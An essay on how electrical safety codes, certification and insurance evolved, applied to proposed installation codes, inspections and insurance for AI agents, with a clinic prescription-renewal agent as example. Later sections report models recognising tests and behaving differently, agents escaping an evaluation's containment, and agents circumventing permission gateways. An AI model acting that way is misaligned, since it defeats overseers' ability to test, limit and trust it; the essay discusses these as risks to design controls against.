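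American insurers had rules in 1881, but a widely agreed code came only in 1897 and product labels in 1906. The delay led to deaths and the loss of buildings, but society could bear it because electricity spread gradually and most failures were local. A bad joint in one shop did not set fire to others with the same wiring, and people could learn from each fire before the next edition of the code. AI capability is spreading faster, with open-weight models now only months behind the best closed ones.

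## What the electrical measures achieved

In the 1970s about 1,100 Americans a year died from electric shock, according to *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, a fact page from ESFI, an industry-backed safety foundation. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) reports 281 deaths in 2020, in a much larger population. Appliances, wiring codes, working practices and public warnings all changed over the same period, so the overall fall can't show which of them saved lives. A fair test needs a measure that began on a known date and targeted one kind of death, so that researchers can check whether that kind fell more than others.

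Product standards do very well on such a test. Installation codes probably saved many lives too, but the figures people quote for them are unreliable. The evidence for licensing electricians is weaker still. There is historical evidence on the effect of insurers' premiums, but few measurements of it.

### Hair dryers

The heating wire in a hair dryer is bare, so if a plugged-in dryer falls into a bath, current can flow through the water and the bather, even with the switch off. Between 1980 and 1986, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) learned of 110 hair dryer electrocutions, most of them in bathtubs.

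Underwriters Laboratories then changed its voluntary standard for household hair dryers twice. From October 1987 it required new dryers to be safe in water when switched off, and from January 1991 when switched on as well. Manufacturers met the standard by building a cut-off device into a large, block-shaped plug. The table gives CPSC staff's death counts from an evaluation in Falvey, Chao and Pollitzer's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2010).

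| Years | Protection in new household dryers | Deaths reported | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–86 | None required | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–90 | When switched off, from October 1987 | 39 | 9.8 |
| 1991–97 | Switched on or off | 12 | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | The same, with most older dryers gone | 3 | 0.3 |

The best study of these deaths is *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012). It is an interrupted time series, which measures how far the death rate after a change departed from the rate before it. The researchers adjusted for the number of dryers in use and for the number of homes with a protective device in the wiring, which would have saved the bather whichever dryer fell in. After those adjustments, the new requirements cut the death rate by 96.6% (margin of error 90.8% to 98.8%), saving about 280 lives between 1987 and 2007.

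Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If deaths had continued at 15.7 a year, there would have been 330 over those 21 years. There were 54, which is 276 fewer.

The weak point is the assumption that deaths would otherwise have continued at the old rate. A dryer lasts four to seven years, so a new rule should take a while to affect deaths, yet they started to fall at about the time of the first change or slightly before. Falvey and colleagues offer two explanations. Some manufacturers comply before a standard takes effect, and by the early 1980s dryers already carried a warning on the cord against using them in the bath. Neither of the study's two adjustments accounts for the warnings.

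Deaths involving other products were falling too. All electrocutions linked to consumer products fell by 52% between 1984 and 2003. If hair-dryer deaths had fallen by that much without any new standard, there would still have been about 7.5 a year, or 128 between 1991 and 2007. CPSC staff knew of only 15. So even on this much harsher assumption, the standard saved more than a hundred people. The staff had expected it to cut deaths by only about half.

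### Why a voluntary standard worked

The market for hair dryers made compliance easy. Three companies sold 92% of American dryers in 2007, and all three followed the standard. CPSC's final rule, *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), estimated that more than 95% of dryers on sale complied. A shopkeeper or customs officer could check a dryer by looking at the plug. Buyers didn't have to install or learn anything. Within about seven years, nearly all the old dryers had worn out.

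The manufacturers were also under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. In 1990 the National Electrical Code required immersion protection, and between 1991 and 2010 there were 30 recalls of dryers that lacked it. Some firms sold unprotected dryers as professional-only products. In 2002 CPSC staff wrote to the industry that they would treat these as defective too if ordinary consumers could buy them. Officials seized shipments at ports and destroyed them.

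In 2011 the commission effectively made the protection a legal requirement by declaring any dryer without it a substantial hazard. According to CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*, the United States must now refuse entry to such dryers, and the rule was still in force in 2026. But even before the 2002 letter, deaths had fallen below one a year. The big manufacturers had brought about most of that reduction by adding the protection, and the law was probably most useful against the last few sellers who had not.

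### Interrupters in the wall

The device in the plug is closely related to the ground-fault circuit interrupter, or GFCI, which American wiring codes had required in buildings for years. A GFCI compares the current going out to an appliance with the current coming back, which is normally equal. If someone touches a live part with one hand and a tap with the other, some of the current returns through the body and the pipe instead. CPSC's *What Is a GFCI?* explains that the interrupter cuts the power once the difference reaches about 0.006 amperes, before the shock can affect the heartbeat. An ordinary 15-ampere fuse would not react, because it allows 2,500 times that current.

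The code has required GFCIs in more and more places. It began with underwater pool lights in 1968, then added outdoor sockets in 1973, bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978, kitchens in 1987, unfinished basements in 1990 and laundry sinks in 2005. Even where a state or town has adopted the code, it typically applies only to new buildings and major renovations.

ESFI counts 491 deaths a year involving consumer products in the 1970s and 41 a year from 2011 to 2023, and puts the fall between 1975 and 2020 at 93%. It estimates that such deaths would be 1,118% higher without GFCIs. Applied to 41 deaths, that would mean about 500 a year, roughly the same as in the 1970s. The estimate therefore implies that GFCIs caused almost the whole fall and that safer appliances made almost no difference. The 2012 study of hair-dryer deaths shows that this is wrong, since it found that the dryers' own protection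 had a large effect even after allowing for GFCIs in homes.

Comparing consumer-product electrocutions with other electrocutions gives a better idea of what GFCIs could have done. On ESFI's figures, deaths that did not involve consumer products fell by about two thirds, from 610 a year to 208. Many of those people died at work or touched power lines, where a GFCI in a bathroom could not have helped. If consumer-product deaths had fallen by the same proportion, there would now be about 165 a year. CPSC's estimates for 2011 to 2020 average 72. The difference of roughly 90 deaths a year is a crude measure of everything that made homes in particular safer, including GFCIs, better appliances and the warnings on them. These totals are not enough to separate the effects of each.

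### The trouble with the counts

Even the size of the fall is uncertain, because CPSC has changed how it counts. An earlier edition of *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway and Siddiqui, 2017) covered 2004 to 2013, and the 2023 edition counted the electrocutions in some of those years again.

| Years | Estimated consumer-product deaths a year | Year of publication |
|---|---|---|
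| 1984–86 | 340 | 2010 |
| 1994–96 | 216 | 2010 |
| 2003 | 160 | 2010 |
| 2004 | 60 | 2017 |
| 2011–13 | 40 | 2017 |
| 2011–13 | About 60 | 2023 |
| 2018–20 | 100 | 2023 |

Deaths are unlikely to have fallen from 160 to 60 in a single year, so a change in method almost certainly explains most of that drop. The two figures for 2011 to 2013 differ because death certificates often record a fatal electric shock without naming what the person was touching, and these certificates were counted in two ways. Staff at first left out certificates from those years that did not explicitly mention a product. Hanway and colleagues later moved many of these to an "unknown" group and assumed that the same share of them involved products as in the cases they could classify.

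This probably explains ESFI's low figure as well. From 2011 to 2020, CPSC staff identified 410 deaths in their files as involving a consumer product, an average of exactly 41 a year. Their national estimate, which allows for unclear and missing certificates, is about 720. ESFI seems to have compared a full estimate for the 1970s with a count of only the identified deaths for recent years. A 93% fall from 491 would leave about 34 deaths in 2020, but CPSC estimates 90 for that year, a fall of about 82%.

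The newer counts also show the death rate rising, from 0.178 per million people in 2011 to 0.347 in 2018. It was still 0.282 in 2020, and Hanway and colleagues found statistical evidence of an upward trend. Much of the increase comes from fractal wood burning, a hobby in which people run high-voltage current through wood to scorch branching patterns into it, often using parts from a microwave oven. CPSC's files contain no deaths from it before 2016 and 65 from 2016 to 2020. Without those, the deaths that staff could identify rose only slightly, from an average of 33 a year from 2011 to 2017 to 37 a year from 2018 to 2020.

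This is poor evidence that the codes stopped working. A transformer's output is a separate circuit, so a GFCI in the wall will generally not detect current that leaves the transformer, passes through a person and returns to it. Rules about kitchen sockets can therefore do little to protect someone who has taken the oven apart.

### Old houses and fires

The codes take effect slowly because houses last a long time. ESFI gives 1978 as the median year of construction for American homes, so about half were built before the code required GFCIs in kitchens. Some owners have added them since, but most weren't required to. The hair-dryer standard avoided this problem because each new dryer came with its own interrupter, even if it was used in an old bathroom.

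The first wiring rules were mainly meant to prevent fires, which still kill more people at home than electric shock does. Dini (2008), in *Residential Electrical System Aging Research Project*, cites an annual average of 24,200 American home fires from wiring and lighting, with 320 deaths. A 1987 CPSC study found that wiring fires were disproportionately common in homes more than 40 years old.

That may not be due to newer codes, because old houses differ from new ones in other ways. Their insulation has aged, and circuits meant for a few lamps now run many appliances. Owners have added extension cords and makeshift branches, and some can't afford proper repairs. Dini also notes that hardly anyone inspects household wiring after it is first installed. The project set out to take wiring and fittings from about 100 old houses, most of them due for demolition, and managed 30. These samples are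 useful for learning how wiring decays, but they can't show how many fires a particular rule prevented. The evidence is therefore weakest on fire, the danger the codes were mainly written to prevent.

### Licensing and the electricians' own safety

Kleiner and Park (2010), in *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction*, used confidential federal records to see whether stricter licensing made electricians and plumbers safer at work. They scored each state on five licensing requirements: a minimum age or education, an apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education. Between 1992 and 2007, the number of states that licensed electricians rose from 38 to 45. Over the same years, injuries serious enough to keep an electrician off work fell from 6.5 to 2.4 per 100 workers.

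Injuries could have fallen for reasons other than licensing, such as federal rules in the 1990s that reduced work on live circuits. The researchers' strictest tests therefore compared each state with itself before and after its rules changed, while allowing for nationwide trends. They found little effect on deaths and mixed results for injuries, though the strictest tests suggested some reduction in injuries.

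That reduction disappeared in a later reworking of the data, which linked stricter rules to *more* reported injuries, though licensed firms may simply keep better records. Continuing education had appeared to shorten electricians' absences after an injury, but in the later analysis it appeared to lengthen them. Because these results reversed as researchers refined their methods, neither version is a sound basis for policy. The effect on pay was clearer. Local licensing was associated with wages about 12% higher, and some individual state requirements with wages about 6 to 8% higher.

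These findings don't rule out that licensing protects electricians. Deaths are rare, so the estimates are consistent with anything from a 30% cut in the death rate for each added requirement to a 25% rise. The injury records also leave out the self-employed, and electricians who work alone may be the most likely to take risks.

More importantly, these figures cover only workers, while states usually justify licensing as protection for the people who will live with the wiring. A bad joint that didn't hurt the electrician may start a fire twenty years later, and that fire would not appear in the data.

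### Does licensing make the public less safe?

The best-known claim about how electrician licensing affects the public is that strict licensing causes deaths. Two economists, Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston, published the comparison behind it in 1981, and opponents of licensing still repeat the claim. Stokes (2014), in *Electrician Licensing in Missouri*, called the study very thorough and presented its result as settled. He argued that licensing makes electricians more expensive, so more people do their own wiring and some of them die. Living Economics, a teaching site, puts the death rate in the seven strictest states at up to ten times the national average.

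That last figure, "up to" ten times the national death rate, can't apply to all seven states. If it did, and they together held a tenth of the population, they would account for every electrocution in the country. The figure must come from one or two small states, where a few deaths in a bad year can multiply the rate.

A deeper problem is that the comparison is weak evidence that having fewer electricians causes more electrocutions. Even Empower Mississippi's *Does occupational licensing protect the public?* relies on that link, though it describes the finding more carefully than most, as more electrocutions in places where licensing has reduced the number of journeyman electricians. A thinly populated farming state may have few electricians for reasons unrelated to licensing, and more deaths because more people move tall machinery under power lines and journeys to hospital are longer. A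 state might also tighten its rules because people keep dying. The later work on electricians found no sign that their own deaths and injuries had prompted new licensing laws, but it doesn't rule out that deaths among the public did, or that deaths prompted the laws of the 1970s.

By ESFI's figures, more than half of the Americans electrocuted in the 1970s were not using a consumer product, and many were at work. High electricians' fees don't explain the death of a roofer whose ladder touches a power line. To support the claim, a study would need to count deaths from household wiring and repairs separately, and follow states as their rules changed. A single comparison between states is only suggestive.

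Pricing experts out of reach could plausibly cause deaths by leading people to do electrical work themselves. *Domestic Deaths from Electrocution* (Camps, 1956), a paper from a London medical school's department of forensic medicine, blamed most such deaths on the householder's ignorance and carelessness, often after amateur wiring. It also reported that accidents were rare when an expert had done the wiring, so it can be used to argue for requiring experts as well as against making them too expensive. Hanway and Siddiqui found that Americans electrocuted by household appliances had most commonly been trying to repair them.

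General reviews of licensing are no more encouraging. In a 1990 report for the US Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster accepted that well-designed licensing can protect the public, but found that it often raises prices and that many restrictions don't seem to improve quality. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020) also found no definitive link between licensing and better service. These reviews cover many trades, from dentists to florists, so they are only weak evidence against licensing work as dangerous as wiring. Still, a proposal to license AI integrators because licensing made electricity safe would rely on a result that nobody has demonstrated.

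### Two cases outside the United States

In 2009 Australia's government began paying for insulation in people's ceilings. New firms quickly entered the market and hired inexperienced workers. Four young installers died, three of them by electrocution, before the government stopped the programme in February 2010. A royal commission later criticised the decision to relax the training requirements. This is the most persuasive case for rules about installers, and those rules would have protected the workers themselves. But the programme had also allowed foil insulation, which conducts electricity, and some workers fixed it with metal staples near live cables. Better training or a ban on foil might have saved them. A licence for electricians would not have covered the dead men, because they were working in a different trade.

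A count of deaths before and after Britain brought household wiring under its building regulations in 2005 would have the same problems as the American figures for GFCIs. Appliances and protective devices were improving anyway, most existing wiring stayed as it was, and the change affected both the standard of the work and who could sign it off. A useful evaluation would have to follow new installations and compare checked ones with unchecked ones.

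### Insurers' premiums

The historical record is good evidence that premiums pressured owners, but it doesn't show how many fires that pressure prevented. To measure that, a researcher would need to compare similar buildings whose owners faced different premiums for the same wiring. Comparing owners who earned a discount with owners who didn't wouldn't be enough, because someone who pays for good wiring is probably careful with the stove as well.

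Insurance premiums also prevent fires only indirectly, by getting owners to follow a code, accept an inspection or buy a certified product. Any lives they saved are therefore already included in what those measures achieved, and a separate figure for insurance would count them twice.

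## Codes and certification for AI in use

Insurers could reward good wiring only because written standards already defined it. For AI agents, that work is about half done. Standards bodies, law schools and bank regulators have published lists of sensible controls, and several companies sell certificates. But most of these lists mention limits without giving numbers, whereas an electrician in 1897 could look up how many amperes a particular wire could carry.

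### A specimen code for the clinic

An installation code for the clinic's renewal agent could fit on one page. If 2,000 of the clinic's patients each take two long-term drugs and every prescription lasts 90 days, the clinic renews about 16,000 prescriptions a year, or 65 each working day.

1. The agent's login can open the record of a patient who has asked for a renewal, and can renew a drug on the clinic's list. It cannot change a dose, start a new drug or write in the field that records a doctor's review. The records and ordering software enforces these limits, whatever the model's instructions.
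2. The ordering software refuses a second renewal of the same drug for the same patient within 60 days. After 100 renewals in a day it closes the agent's connection, and only a named doctor can reopen it.
3. A doctor approves every renewal of a blood thinner, and every renewal for a patient with a new diagnosis or hospital stay since the last review. The doctor does this through a login that the agent cannot use.
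4. The system logs every request, every record opened, every order and every refusal, with the time and the version of the model. The agent's login cannot alter or delete the log.
5. Anyone on the staff can cut the agent off within a minute. The clinic tries the switch every month and keeps a way to renew prescriptions without the agent.
6. Before first use, the agent works through 600 old cases, including 100 that a doctor ought to see, and the integrator records the results. A new model, new instructions or a new connection to other software ends the approval until the integrator repeats the test. If the approved model is unavailable, the agent stops instead of switching to another.

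This code would have limited most of the accidents imagined earlier. The agent that misread a date and tried to send four hundred renewals twice would have stopped at a hundred. The agent that filled in the doctor's review could not have written in that field. A doctor would have seen the request from the man with the stomach ulcer before any blood thinner went out, though that helps only if the ulcer is in the patient's record.

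If the cap trips on ordinary busy days, staff will soon raise it or reopen the connection without looking. If patients' requests arrive roughly independently and average 65 a day, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 8 (the square root of 65). A total of 100 is more than four standard deviations above the average, so chance alone will almost never produce it. The Tuesday after a long weekend might produce it, and a doctor would then have to look at the queue.

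A national code couldn't set the cap at 100, because a large hospital would reach that in a morning. It could instead specify how to calculate the cap, for example as 50% above the busiest day of the past year. Someone would have to choose that margin by judgment, as engineers did in 1896 when they decided how warm a wire could get.

Most of these rules are familiar. Logs, kill switches, approved lists of tools, rate limits and human approval for sensitive actions all appear in Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), which cites a Reuters report, American bank examiners already ask what technical limits a bank has put on its AI, how people review its output, whether it has a kill switch and who may step in. The specimen code adds the numbers and specifies which software enforces each limit.

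It also matters which agents need a code at all. In a November guide for its examiners, the OCC (2026), the US agency that supervises national banks, gave a sensible answer, which is to base the strictness of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the AI is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

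### What an inspector could check

An inspector with the agent's login and a free afternoon could settle a good deal.

| Rule | What the inspector could do | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Use the agent's login to try to change a dose | Whether an unknown flaw in the software offers another way in |
| Cap | Send 101 dummy renewals and see whether the last one fails | Whether 100 is the right number |
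| Approval | Try to renew a blood thinner without a doctor | Whether the doctor thinks about each case |
| Log | Try to delete an entry; compare a day's orders with the pharmacy's records | Whether the log captures why the agent acted |
| Stop | Use the switch and time it | Whether anyone would notice a problem soon enough to use it |
| Retesting | Compare the running model with the approved one; read the test results | Whether the agent does as well with new patients as with old cases |

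The approval rule is the easiest to satisfy without achieving its purpose. The inspector can confirm that an order waits for a doctor, but a tired doctor may press "approve" forty times in two minutes. The log's timestamps would show this. An inspector could also add a few plainly wrong dummy renewals to the queue and count how many the doctor catches.

When retesting, the inspector needs to know which model is running. If the weights are on a computer that the clinic or its integrator controls, the inspector can easily check by calculating a hash of the weights and comparing it with the one on the certificate. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one of the file's numbers produces a different hash. With a closed model, the weights are on the developer's computers, so the clinic has to trust the developer's version label.

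Open-weight models have an advantage for certification because their developers cannot quietly change a clinic's copy. The developers also cannot recall the models, which makes source controls weak.

A host could still run a different file from the one it showed the inspector. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, a standard meant to deal with this kind of problem. TRACE provides evidence from hardware about what an agent does while it runs, as Poireault reported in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). Such schemes generally have a chip sign a record of the software running on it, so that the machine's operator can't easily forge the record. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), the aim is to help prove that agents and open-weight models handle sensitive data according to an organisation's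 policy. That is useful evidence that the clinic followed its rules, though it can't show that the rules were good.

### What today's certificates cover

An electrical safety label on a household product means that an outside laboratory tested the design and keeps checking the factory. Buyers of AI can easily assume that a certificate means the same thing when it covers something else.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is used to certify how an organisation manages AI. DQS, a certification company, calls it the first such standard for AI. An auditor first reviews the organisation's methods for assessing risk and its lines of responsibility. In the second stage, according to ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, the auditor tests how these work in practice, including whether they match the AI systems in use.

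Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024. The certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, which customers use to build applications on AI models. AWS passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. A clinic that built its agent on Bedrock could take the certificate as a sign that Amazon manages the service in an orderly way, but could not learn from it whether the clinic's own agent could change a dose.

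AIUC-1 examines the agent itself more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it for AI agents in 2025. *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC authorised, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The applicant chooses which agents to put forward. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the applicant close them, and then attacks the agent with tricks a hostile user might try. It also checks for invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. The auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

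Another audit firm, Sensiba, says auditors must read the code, settings and logs of the system in actual use, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that include limiting an agent's access to only the data its task requires, which is close to the first rule of the specimen code.

The scheme's weakness is its structure. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor picks its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" either, so the vendor also decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies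 before 2008, whose income came from the companies they rated.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if agents they had certified caused losses. This is a reasonable argument, since much the same incentive kept Merrill's laboratory honest, but it depends on who pays the claims. The fire insurers covered the fire losses themselves, whereas a company that only sold policies on another insurer's behalf would have much less to lose from a lenient test.

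The ISO scheme is stricter than AIUC-1 about conflicts of interest. ISO's separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), bars them from consulting for their ISO 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) reproduces this clause for certifiers in India. Under AIUC-1, the company that tests the agent by attacking it also helps the applicant prepare for the tests. The ISO examiners are more independent, but they look mainly at management.

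AIUC-1 is nevertheless spreading. BSI, Britain's national standards body, now sells it too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In October 2026 AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountants' report on how a service company protects its customers' data, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

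UL Solutions, the company that grew out of Merrill's Underwriters Laboratories, also certifies products that use AI. It published UL 3115, the document behind the scheme, in October 2025. According to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, the scheme covers products from circuit breakers with AI-based safety functions to customer-service chatbots, and a product that passes may carry a UL Mark. Qcells and Omniconn were the first two companies to earn certification. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which UL's *Product Glossary* defines as a document that UL writes and owns itself, without the consensus process behind a full standard.

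Merrill's engineers tested the products themselves. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, says that for now it delivers its AI certification "entirely through document review", with customers submitting documents that show how they built the product. Slone also says in the interview that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which seems to contradict this unless he means that reviewers check the customer's own test results. The service description supports that reading, since it mentions reviewing "design and testing evidence". A UL Mark on a chatbot may therefore be backed by much less evidence than a UL label on a kettle, though buyers will probably trust both for the same reason.

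The US government sets no certificate of its own. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands: standards led by industry, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. It doesn't mention certification. In October the institute and two security agencies issued voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) addresses mainly organisations that train and test advanced agents, though its authors say deployers may use it too. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's new official term for AI, adopted after an executive order, and the practices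 cover systems that exist today.)

Banking is the American industry closest to having inspections, because examiners already visit banks. The OCC's guide has sixteen parts, covering topics from an AI agent's permitted actions to evidence that its controls still work. It fills a gap, since the OCC's principles for managing model risk apply only to older kinds of AI. But it sets no expectations that banks must meet, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so an examiner can ask about a kill switch, but the guide doesn't require the bank to have one.

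In Europe, the AI Act gives standards more legal weight. A high-risk system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards in 2023, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covered the maker's quality management. Makers of most kinds of high-risk system assess their own compliance, without a certificate from an outside body. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, along with products that already needed outside assessment under other laws, such as many medical devices.

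| Scheme | What it certifies | Who examines | How often | How a certificate ends | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management process | An accredited certification company | Periodic follow-up audits; full recertification after three years | The certifier suspends or withdraws it | DQS; ERM CVS; ISO/IEC 42006 |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent, within the limits the applicant sets | AIUC runs the tests; an approved auditor reviews the evidence | Audit every year; tests at least every three months | It lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the tests stop | Zeltser; AIUC-1 vendors and auditors |
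| UL 3115 | One version of a product for one use | UL Solutions | Monitoring and recertification, with no stated interval | No stated procedure | UL Solutions |
| AI Act standards | A high-risk system and its maker's quality management | Usually the maker; an outside body for some systems | After any substantial modification; outside certificates last four or five years at most | The outside body suspends or withdraws it | The AI Act |

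None of these is quite an installation inspection. AIUC-1 comes closest when the organisation using the agent applies, because the tests then cover the tools and data connected to the agent. When a vendor applies, the clinic has to find out whether the certificate covers the model, tools and records the clinic will use. Zeltser advises buyers to ask about this and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

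There is no good evidence yet that any of these certificates prevents accidents. UL Solutions and Schellman recommend theirs as a way to win customers' trust and prepare for regulators' questions, but cite no comparison of incidents in certified and uncertified systems. The agent and product schemes began only in 2025. A useful study would have to count errors per thousand actions, since agents that do more make more mistakes. Companies that volunteer for certification are probably more careful to begin with, so the study would also have to account for that difference. The study of hair dryers could avoid that problem because nearly the whole market changed at a known date.

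### The trouble with testing a model

Even a well-run laboratory would have difficulty making an AI label mean what an electrical one does.

Companies often change models without the consultation that Merrill's laboratory required. An integrator may replace an agent's model several times a year, and a developer may adjust a closed model without its customers noticing. Under AIUC-1, a change for the worse could go undetected for almost three months, until the next test. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the maker planned and documented those changes in advance. Requiring a complete new certificate for every update would also be unsafe, because clinics would put off installing fixes.

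An agent's behaviour also depends on its setting. A kettle works much the same in any kitchen, but an agent may do well with one clinic's records and badly with another's because the second clinic abbreviates drug names differently. The sepsis tool that seemed accurate until hospitals used it had a similar problem. Slone accordingly says a UL certificate applies to a specific version and use at one point in time. A clinic that connects a certified agent to its own unusual records has therefore, in effect, made a new product.

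The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Unlike electrical wiring, a model can then behave differently during the inspection. Replaying real cases from the log, without marking them as tests, should make it harder for the model to tell. But the problem gets worse as models become more capable, and a clean result from a model that recognised the test is very weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

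The most basic difficulty is that nobody has a theory that predicts when a model will fail. Once Kennelly had measured how current heats a few wires, he could work out how it would heat others, but people who study attacks on AI are still agreeing on their vocabulary. NIST (2026) published a draft list of types of attack and defence in November to establish "a common language", and asked for comments by 18 December.

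Without such a theory, testers have to count errors over many test cases. If an agent gets a share *p* of cases wrong, the chance that it passes *n* independent test cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out an error rate if an agent with that rate would pass every case less than 5% of the time, so ruling out a rate of *p* takes about 3/*p* cases without an error.

If the agent got all 600 of the specimen code's old cases right, that would therefore rule out error rates above about 0.5%. At 65 renewals a day, an agent with an error rate just below that would still make a mistake about every three working days. To show that the agent makes fewer than one mistake a year, the integrator would need about 48,000 cases without an error, which is three years of the clinic's work.

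The same arithmetic applies in Utah, where doctors check the first 250 orders in each group of drugs before they go out. Even finding no errors in those 250 would only rule out error rates above about 1.2%. The later monthly sample can be as small as 5%, which for a clinic of this size is about 68 orders, and finding no errors in a month's sample rules out only error rates above 4%. If someone replaced the model with a much worse one, the monthly samples might not reveal the change for months. That is a strong reason to retest after every change of model instead of waiting for routine checks.

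All these figures are close to the best that testing can do, and they also assume that the test cases resemble future patients.

### Limits outside the model

The most useful reply to these objections is that an inspector can test what surrounds the model without understanding the model itself. The cap in the specimen code is a counter in ordinary software. If it refuses the inspector's 101st order, it will also refuse the agent's, whatever the model "intends" and whether or not it has noticed a test. An afternoon of testing with dummy orders gives better assurance about the cap than 48,000 old cases give about the agent's judgment.

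When the integrator installs a new model, the permissions, the cap, the log and the switch stay the same, so only the agent's handling of cases needs a new test. That makes the retesting rule much easier to follow.

The electrical evidence favors this approach, since the cut-off in a hair dryer's plug worked without any effort from the buyer. The nearest AI counterpart would be a gateway, software between the agent and the ordering system that checks permissions, counts orders, holds some for approval and keeps the log. The companies that make clinics' record software could supply it with the limits already switched on. Because the gateway would change far less often than the models behind it, a laboratory could spend weeks attacking it before certifying it. If a few companies supplied most clinics, one standard could reach nearly all of them, as happened with hair dryers.

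A gateway must distinguish an agent's orders from a doctor's. If an agent uses a doctor's login, as people often let software do for convenience, the cap and the approval rule both fail. NIST's work on agents may help. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how agents should identify themselves, and is part of a series that also covers how they get permission to act.

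A capable agent might still get around the gateway. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation that was supposed to contain them, and the American agencies' practices now define a "control incident" as one in which agents, without instructions to do so, take significant actions that compromise the limits their operator set. When the inspector tries to change a dose and fails, this shows that the obvious route is closed, but an agent good at finding software flaws might discover another. Running the gateway on a separate computer, ideally one belonging to the pharmacy network or the record-software company, would help, because an agent that took over the clinic's machines would still be subject to the cap.

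Many useful agents are also hard to confine. The renewal agent has a short list of permitted actions, so the code that covers it can be short too. An assistant that reads a manager's email, browses the web and writes programs needs broad permissions to be useful, and nobody could list in advance everything it should be able to do. Spending caps, separate approval for payments and a log it can't edit are still worth having, but an inspector who checked all of these would know much less about what the assistant might do than about what the renewal agent might do.

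A permitted action can still be wrong. The gateway would let through a renewal of an ordinary blood-pressure tablet for a patient who had fainted twice that week, because the drug is on the list, the day's count of 40 is within the limit, and the clinic has entered no new diagnosis. Only someone who read her message properly would catch the mistake. To prevent such mistakes, the clinic still depends on the quality of the model, the doctor who checks a sample, and the pharmacist.

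## Insurance for AI deployers

Suppose the renewal goes out to the patient who had fainted twice, and she faints again on the stairs, breaks a hip and sues the clinic. The clinic sends the claim to its insurer, which may pay it, contest it or deny coverage under a clause about AI. The insurer's decision matters to other clinics too, because an insurer that expects to pay for such accidents has a reason to prevent them.

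### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can charge a clinic less if the ordering software caps renewals by the clinic's AI agent. It can make the clinic pay the first $20,000 of any claim, so that the clinic still loses money if it is careless. It can require the cap and the log as a condition of cover, send someone to test them, and refuse to pay if the clinic had switched them off. It can fund research into accidents across all its customers, a wider set than any single clinic sees. It can also decline to cover the agent.

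Insurance also creates what economists call moral hazard, since a clinic that doesn't have to pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where the insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than make up for the moral hazard. Scholars agree that this sometimes happens but disagree about how often.

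Insurers can occasionally do more to prevent losses than their customers would, because an insurer benefits when one precaution protects several customers. For example, a brick house protects the neighbours from fire, which benefits a company that insures the whole street but not the owner of the house. Similarly, an insurer of 300 clinics gains from finding a fault in the record software they all use, while each clinic would rather somebody else paid for the search.

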